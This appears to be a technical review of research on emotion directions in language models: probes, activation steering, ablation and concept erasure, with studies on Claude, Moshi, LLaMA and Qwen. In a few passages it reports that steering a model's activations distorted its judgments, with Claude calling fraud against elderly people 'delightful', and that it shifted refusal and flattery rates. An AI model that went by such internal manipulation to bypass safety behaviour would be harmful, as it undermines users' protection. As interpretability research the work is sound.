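If a probe can tell sad texts from happy ones at layer 5 of LLaMA-3.2-3B (18% of depth), it is tempting to conclude that pushing the activations across the probe's boundary would make the model write more cheerfully. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. A hyperplane separates the activations of sad texts from those of happy ones.
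2. The hyperplane's normal, the direction at right angles to it, points from the sad activations towards the happy ones.
3. Later layers respond to that direction when they compute the output.
4. A push along it changes the writing in the intended way and leaves everything else intact.

High probe accuracy on new texts supports only the first claim.

The normal to the boundary can point in a different direction from the line between the class averages. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the two were 56 degrees apart. Moving an activation along the normal can take it across the boundary into a region that contains no activations from sad or happy texts. The later layers were not trained on such activations.

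Later layers may also not use the direction. At layer 5, the vector for "funeral" has to distinguish that word from thousands of others, and a probe can use that information to learn which words are gloomy. Later layers may use the word's identity without using its gloominess as such.

Even when a direction affects the output, the effect may not match the emotion the direction represents. Suppose a user tells an assistant about an eviction, and a researcher pushes the tokens of that message towards sadness. If the model then processes the message as sadder, a well-trained assistant will probably reply more gently and warmly.

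Testing whether a direction changes what the model writes is harder in the early layers. Activations there mainly reflect the words just read, so adding a large vector may amount to replacing some of those words. The effect must also pass through more than twenty later layers, which can cancel or change it. The norm of the residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, so a vector that is relatively large at layer 5 may be relatively small by layer 27.

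### Adding and removing a direction

To steer a model with a direction v, researchers change the activation h at one or more layers while the model runs:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

‖h‖ is the length of the activation, so α = 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as the activation. A negative α reverses the vector's direction. Some researchers use the average or median activation length at that layer instead of ‖h‖.

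Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace:

h′ = h − βQQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and QQᵀh is the part of h inside it. A β of 1 removes that part, and a β of 0.5 halves it. For a single direction v, Q is v/‖v‖.

Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, can show that the direction is able to affect the output, but the model may never produce such large values along it in ordinary use. Ablation, which removes the direction, comes closer to testing whether the model needs it. Any change to the activations can disrupt a model, so the results of both methods need to be compared with those of same-sized changes along random directions.

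### Preferences in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between every pair, in both orders, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Then they added an emotion vector to the tokens describing half of the activities, at middle layers and with a strength of α = 0.5, and repeated the comparisons.

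Adding the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win 77% of them after the gain and 15% after the loss. Across the 35 vectors tested, the more closely a vector's readings had followed Claude's preferences without steering, the more it raised the ratings when added (r = 0.85).

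The vectors clearly affect the choice, but perhaps partly by distorting how the model reads the options. Sofroniew and colleagues also had Claude describe the activities under steering. With "blissful" at α = 0.3, it called defrauding elderly people "delightful and heartwarming". At 0.5, the reply no longer mentioned fraud and was about brightening someone's day. The preference experiment used 0.5, so some of the 212 points may come from activities the model was no longer reading correctly.

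The result most relevant to early layers is in an appendix, where Sofroniew and colleagues repeated the experiment at different layers with "blissful" and "hostile". Readings along the vectors correlated with preference about equally well across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. They suggest that attention heads in those layers read the emotion from the activity's tokens when the model chooses.

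A direction can therefore be equally informative at two layers but affect the output at only one. However, the check covers only two vectors, and it is unclear how close the earliest tested layer was to the input.

The effect of steering also depends on the question. In another experiment, the researchers steered the first words of Claude's reply, applying the vectors about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. Asked "How does he feel?" under the "angry" vector, Claude described a man with clenched fists and bared teeth. Steering also made the matching emotion words more probable when the question was "How do you feel?", but the sample reply under "angry" described a system that was functioning properly and ready to help.

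### Three emotions with almost the same direction

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, steered Moshi, a 32-layer speech model that listens and talks at the same time. The emotion is in the delivery rather than the words. Kuli ran 800 recordings per emotion, from ten speakers, through the model as if Moshi were producing them. Each emotion's direction was the average activation on its recordings minus the average on neutral ones.

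Linear probes could identify the emotions at all three layers where Kuli later steered the model. Each test used speakers whose recordings were not in the probe's training data. Layer 0 is the output of the first layer.

| What the probe separates | Chance | Layer 0 (0%) | Layer 8 (25%) | Layer 24 (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy and sad | 50% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Angry and happy | 50% | 57% | 69% | 75% |
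| Angry, happy and surprised | 33% | 52% | 66% | 68% |
| All four emotions and neutral | 20% | 47% | 60% | 55% |

With only 120 recordings per pair, the 57% for angry and happy at layer 0 could be chance, but happy and sad are already easy to separate there.

Kuli then added the directions at layers 0, 8 and 24 at the same time while Moshi read out 720 emotionally neutral sentences. Another model, emotion2vec, estimated the probability of each emotion from the sound. The table compares these estimates with those for recordings of people expressing each emotion.

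| Direction added | Requested emotion | Happy | Requested emotion in real speech | Words transcribed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16% | – | 24% |
| Angry | 18% | 33% | 72% | 32% |
| Happy | 48% | 48% | 63% | 62% |
| Sad | 65% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| Surprised | 14% | 46% | 46% | 72% |

Adding the anger or surprise direction mainly made Moshi's speech sound happy. The pattern was similar when Moshi generated its own words in conversation. Four random directions of the same size barely changed the emotion scores, so the emotion directions have a real effect, though not the intended one for anger and surprise.

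The angles between the directions explain much of this. Kuli computed each emotion's direction at layer 24 twice, using two separate groups of five speakers. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, while "angry" from one group had a cosine of 0.60 with "surprised" from the other. The two "happy" directions had a cosine of 0.60, compared with 0.59 between "happy" and "surprised". Switching from "angry" or "happy" to "surprised" therefore changed the direction little more than switching speakers did. "Sad" was much more distinct, and the cosine between its two directions was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion.

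A probe can still distinguish anger from happiness because it can use small but consistent differences. The average differences from neutral speech, like Jeong's vectors, retain what the emotions share, probably high arousal in this case.

Removing the common part helped only with anger. When Kuli removed half of it, the score for anger rose from 18% to 29%, and the score for happiness in the same clips fell from 33% to 16%. Removing all of it lowered the anger score to 2%, so the common part is needed to make the speech sound angry. Surprise scored worse with every removal.

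Moshi's audio output also limits what steering can achieve. When Kuli passed real recordings through the model, the output kept 85% of the original happiness score but only 40% of the anger score. Steering reached 25% of the anger score of real speech, or 56% of the score that remained after real speech passed through the model. About half of the shortfall therefore doesn't come from the choice of direction.

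Sadness scored 65% in the steered speech and 45% in real speech, but this apparent overshoot may be due to the measurement. Kuli excluded nearly silent clips from the steered speech but not from the real speech. In another set of real recordings with the same exclusion, sadness scored 72%. No human listeners checked the scores.

### Pushing along a probe's normal

A probe's normal might be a better direction to push along than Kuli's average differences, since probes could separate emotions that those differences confused. Choi and Weber tried this in LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, using the normals of their joy and anger probes at the three layers where accuracy rose most over the previous layer. The appendix doesn't name those layers. Choi and Weber added a unit-length push at every token while the model responded to "Write one sentence." Three people then rated 80 of the sentences from 1 to 10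 without knowing how each had been steered.

Sentences steered towards joy scored 7.29 for pleasantness and those steered towards anger 1.08. But the anger sentences scored only 2.43 for coherence, compared with 8.45 for joy. With a direct push towards anger, fewer than half of the word tokens were in an English dictionary, and about 40% of those were swear words. Choi and Weber suggest that the push may have moved the activations into a region that later layers can't handle.

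The direct pushes towards joy and anger have the same length and run along the same line in opposite directions. The normal alone therefore can't explain the incoherence, and the starting point must matter too. A chat model asked for a sentence may start closer to joy than to anger. Choi and Weber tried to avoid the problem by combining a push towards neutral with one from neutral to anger, but coherence didn't improve.

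It is also unclear how much the push towards joy changed the sentences. The raters saw no unsteered sentences, and an ordinary sentence from a chat model might score nearly as high as 7.29. There was no random direction for comparison either. The experiment is good evidence that a probe's normal vector can affect the output, but much weaker evidence that it gives control over tone.

Sun and colleagues (2026) used axes for valence and arousal instead of a boundary between two emotions. According to Choi and Weber's summary, they computed emotion vectors in three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, then used regression to find the combinations of principal components that best matched valence and arousal. Steering along these axes shifted the valence and arousal of the generated text steadily as the steering strength increased.

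Arousal steering also affected how often the models refused requests or flattered the user. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that words typical of refusals are unpleasant and low in arousal, so steering along the axes changes their probability. This is plausible for steering near the output, but a change made at layer 5 would have to persist through most of the network before it could affect word scores in this way.

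### Steering neurons and attention heads

Wang and colleagues compared steering the whole residual stream of LLaMA-3.2-3B with changing selected parts of the model. To steer the whole stream, they added their emotion vectors at the last input token in layers 11 to 20 of 28 (39 to 71% of depth). At each layer, the added vector was about 14% as long as the activation. The prompt no longer asked for any emotion, and GPT-4o-mini classified 91% of the replies as having the intended tone. Only surprise was much lower, at 68%.

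For the alternative, they looked for the neurons and attention heads that write the emotion into the residual stream. An MLP neuron j adds a fixed vector d_j multiplied by its activation g_j, so its contribution to the emotion direction v is

c_j = g_j (d_j · v)

They ranked neurons by this number and heads by how far the reading along v fell when they switched each head off. For each emotion, they selected 560 neurons and heads, ten times the number of attention and MLP sublayers, and called the selection a circuit. Adding the typical activity for an emotion to its circuit gave the intended tone in 99.65% of replies.

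The circuits' gain over steering may not come from greater precision alone, because the circuits include components from every layer, whereas steering used only ten layers. GPT-4o-mini was also told which emotion to look for and gave only a yes or no, so its answers are weak evidence of the quality of the writing.

Results on Qwen2.5-7B were much worse. Adding the vectors produced the intended tone in 93% of replies for happiness and surprise, but in fewer than 5% for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. The circuits at double strength succeeded in 66% of replies on average, but in only 18% for anger. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. Yet when the prompt asked for one of those four emotions, Qwen wrote in that tone 87 to 96% of the time.

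A control on Qwen also weakens the claim that the selected heads are special. Switching off the top-ranked head in every layer lowered the emotion reading by 62 to 153, depending on the emotion, while switching off a random head in every layer lowered it by 129. Switching off eight random heads per layer still had more than half the effect of switching off the top eight. In the same kind of control on neurons, the selected neurons had a much larger effect than random ones.

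### Erasing what a probe can read

Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, tests whether a model uses the information that a probe can read from its activations. The researcher removes that information and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. If they don't, the model probably wasn't using the information in the form that the probe found.

Removing one probe's normal usually leaves information that another linear probe can use. In the two-dimensional example, the best probe separates sad from happy with 87% accuracy. Removing its normal still leaves a difference between the class averages, and a new probe trained on what remains reaches 68%. The original method therefore repeats the process of training a probe and removing its normal until no linear probe beats guessing. In a real model, this can take many rounds and remove much other information.

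LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), published in 2023, does it in one step. It relies on the fact that a linear probe trained by a method such as logistic regression can't improve on guessing if all classes have the same average activation. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. For two equally common classes whose averages differ by δ and which share the covariance matrix Σ, the formula is

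h′ = h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹h) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where h is measured from the overall average. The fraction measures how far an activation lies towards one class, using the best probe's direction Σ⁻¹δ. The formula then subtracts that amount along δ, the difference of means. In the example, this changes the activations by an average squared distance of 2.25. Simply projecting out δ would also make the averages equal, but the change would be 4.5.

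Both methods are harder to interpret at an early layer. After linear erasure at layer 5, the activations can still contain enough information to identify the word "funeral", and later layers can use it to recompute that the word is sad. Unchanged output would therefore be weak evidence about whether the model uses emotion. Worse output might occur because the erasure made some words harder to identify.

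### Removing emotion directions from a sentiment task

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed emotion directions from two small chat models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, and tested how well the models still classified texts as positive or negative. They used Reddit comments to compute a direction for each of eight emotions, relative to the average of the other seven. The directions sum to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. The researchers chose layer 14 of 24 for the smaller model (58% of depth) and layer 18 of 36 for the larger one (50%), based on how well the directions distinguished emotions.

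A probe that used only the eight readings classified tweets with 89% accuracy in the smaller model and 91% in the larger. Removing the whole subspace from the tweet's tokens lowered the models' own accuracy from about 87% to 78%, which is still far above chance, so the models must have had the information elsewhere. Part of it may already have reached the tokens after the tweet, which the researchers left unchanged.

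Removing seven random dimensions lowered the score by less than one point, but the comparison is unfair because activations are much larger along the emotion directions than along random ones, so removing the emotion subspace changes them more. Khan and colleagues therefore reduced β for each text until both removals changed the activations by the same amount.

| Extra accuracy lost by removing emotion directions instead of random ones | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
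|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |
| Film reviews | 0.66 points | 0.57 points |

The matched removals were far from complete. The size of the change is proportional to β, and the average sizes imply that β was about 0.4 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger.

Each test used 600 texts, so the losses on tweets amount to about 14 and 7 tweets. Both losses remained significant after a correction for testing eight effects, but the loss in the larger model was only just significant (p = 0.042), and a stricter confidence interval for it includes zero. Neither effect on film reviews was significant after the correction. Khan and colleagues had already looked at the tweet sample in earlier work and call both analyses exploratory.

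The result on tweets doesn't establish that the models use emotion as such. The emotion subspace contains 57 to 59% of the squared length of a direction fitted to positive and negative tweets, while a random subspace contains about 1% or less. Removing the emotion subspace therefore removes much of what distinguishes positive from negative tweets, whether or not the models represent joy or fear separately. A harder comparison would remove seven other directions along which real texts vary a lot, such as those that separate topics.

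Khan and colleagues also steered the models, and their results depended heavily on whether they first removed one component from the direction. At the chosen layers, that component accounted for more than 99% of the variation among neutral texts. In the smaller model, removing it raised the valence direction's cosine with the tweet sentiment direction from 0.08 to 0.72. The original direction changed the models' preference for the word "positive" by less than the most effective of 50 random directions, but with the component removed, it had a larger effect than all 50 in both models and on both kinds of text.

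### How few experiments reach the early layers

Most of these studies intervened in the middle of the network. The last column gives the length of the added vector as a share of the activation's length at each layer.

| Study | Model | Layers steered | Depth | Length of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues, preferences | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | middle layers | not disclosed | 50% |
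| Kuli | Moshi | 0, 8 and 24 together | 0, 25 and 75% | 30, 22 and 7% |
| Choi and Weber | LLaMA-3-70B | three, not named | – | one unit |
| Wang and colleagues, steering | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 11 to 20 | 39–71% | 14% |
| Khan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 | 58% | 1–5% |
| Khan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 50% | 1–5% |

Only Kuli is known to have steered a model within the first quarter of its layers, and most of the steering was applied there. But Kuli always steered three layers together, so the effect of steering layer 0 or layer 8 alone is unknown. Kuli reports that spreading the steering across the three layers worked better than concentrating it, but gives no results for single layers.

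Wang and colleagues pushed every sublayer of LLaMA-3.2-3B separately, including the earliest, to decide how to distribute their circuits. They measured how far each push moved the final activation along the emotion direction, not what the model wrote. They reserved a minimum number of components for every sublayer so that the lower layers would be included, which suggests that selecting components by influence alone would have favoured the later layers.

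None of these studies changed only the first quarter of a text model's layers and then examined the tone of its writing. It would be simple to do this with an open model such as LLaMA-3.2-3B. A researcher could add a happiness direction to the model's activations for a user's message at layer 5, then ask the model both to answer the message and to copy it out. The researcher could repeat the test with random directions of the same length, and with the happiness direction added at layer 14 instead. If the model writes "wedding" when copying the word "funeral", the added direction has changed the words rather than the emotion.
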